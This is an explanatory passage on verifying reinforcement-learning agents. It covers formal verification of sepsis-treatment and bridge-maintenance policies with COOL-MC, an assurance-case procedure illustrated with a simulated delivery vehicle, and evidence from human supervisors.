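In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained an agent to treat simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with repeated doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Other researchers had built the simulation from about 17,000 patient records. The agent receives 47 measurements of the patient's condition and treatment, and earns a reward of 1 if the patient survives.

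The agent scored perfectly on the usual measure, with its patients surviving as often as the simulation allows under any policy. Gross then removed the measurements one at a time to see how the policy changed, and also ranked their influence on the agent's decisions. The agent relied mostly on the doses the patient had already received, and much less on how the patient's condition was developing. It may have learned to continue whatever treatment was under way.

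This finding doesn't prove that the agent is dangerous, since no policy does better in the simulation. But the records reflect the habits of those patients' doctors, and earlier doses might be a poor guide to what a patient needs in a hospital where doctors prescribe differently. The explanation therefore shows where to test next, for example on patients whose earlier doses were unusual for their condition. Random tests in the same simulation would not have revealed this possible weakness, because the agent already does as well there as any policy can.

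### Exact probabilities in a model of the world

Gross used formal verification to calculate the survival probability instead of estimating it from samples. The method needs a model that lists every state, every action and the probability of each outcome. Once the agent's policy fixes the action in every state, a program called a model checker can compute the exact probability of any event of interest.

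A simplified example from Gross's paper has only two decision points. At the first, treatment A leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to a second decision point with probability 0.7. Treatment B leads to the second decision point with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. From the second decision point, the patient survives with probability 0.8. The survival probabilities are:

Treatment A: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86

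Treatment B: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

No policy can do better than 0.86 in this model. For larger problems, COOL-MC, the software Gross used, saves work by building only the states that the agent's policy can reach.

*COOL-MC* (2026) applies the same software to an agent that schedules maintenance for a network of bridges. It reports a 3.55 per cent probability of bridge failure under the agent's policy, with no margin of sampling error. The paper recommends a cycle in which developers train, verify, explain and refine the agent, then verify it again to confirm that the refinement removed the problem.

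The results are exact only for the model. If the real bridges decay faster than the model assumes, the true probability of failure is higher than 3.55 per cent, and further computation on the model won't reveal that. The paper suggests using a small model to debug agents that were trained in a larger or more complicated environment. This is a reasonable way to find faults, but a guarantee for the small model does not carry over to the larger environment. Somebody also has to decide beforehand what probability of failure is acceptable, because the calculation doesn't determine that.

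### Assembling the evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. To build one, engineers have to write down the premises that a user study leaves out and say what supports each. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt an existing procedure for such cases to reinforcement learning. The procedure has six stages: setting the scope, defining safety requirements, managing data, training the agent, verifying it and deploying it. If verification shows that the agent misses a requirement, the engineers return to an earlier stage.

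Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach its destination before its energy runs out. On the way, it has to avoid an obstacle and limit its time in zones that could damage its cargo. The engineers set three requirements before training:

- The vehicle reaches its destination with a probability of at least 0.6.
- It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, a limit that came from a study of possible hazards.
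- It hits the obstacle in no more than 10 per cent of missions. (This is the likeliest reading of an awkwardly worded requirement.)

Requirements like these make "trustworthy" a claim that test results can contradict. If the vehicle completed 70 of 100 randomly chosen missions, that would be good evidence that it met the first requirement, because a vehicle with a true success rate of only 60 per cent would do that well about 2 or 3 per cent of the time. Completing 65 would be weak evidence. An independent team plans the verification, which makes it harder for developers to choose tests they know the agent will pass.

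Imrie and colleagues also ask whether the simulator reproduces the real vehicle's movements and covers the places where it will drive. These checks address the premise about deployment, but only for conditions someone anticipated. The last stage therefore includes testing the agent inside the complete system and logging its errors.

User studies are relevant to this argument when safety depends partly on a human supervisor. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends computational reliabilism to teams of people and AI. It treats evidence that a team outperforms both the person and the AI alone as one sign that the team is reliable. For the delivery vehicle, the relevant evidence would be how often supervisors stop it in time. If an explanation raised the share of dangerous errors they catch from 80 to 90 per cent, it would halve the number they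 miss, though the vehicle itself would be no more trustworthy.
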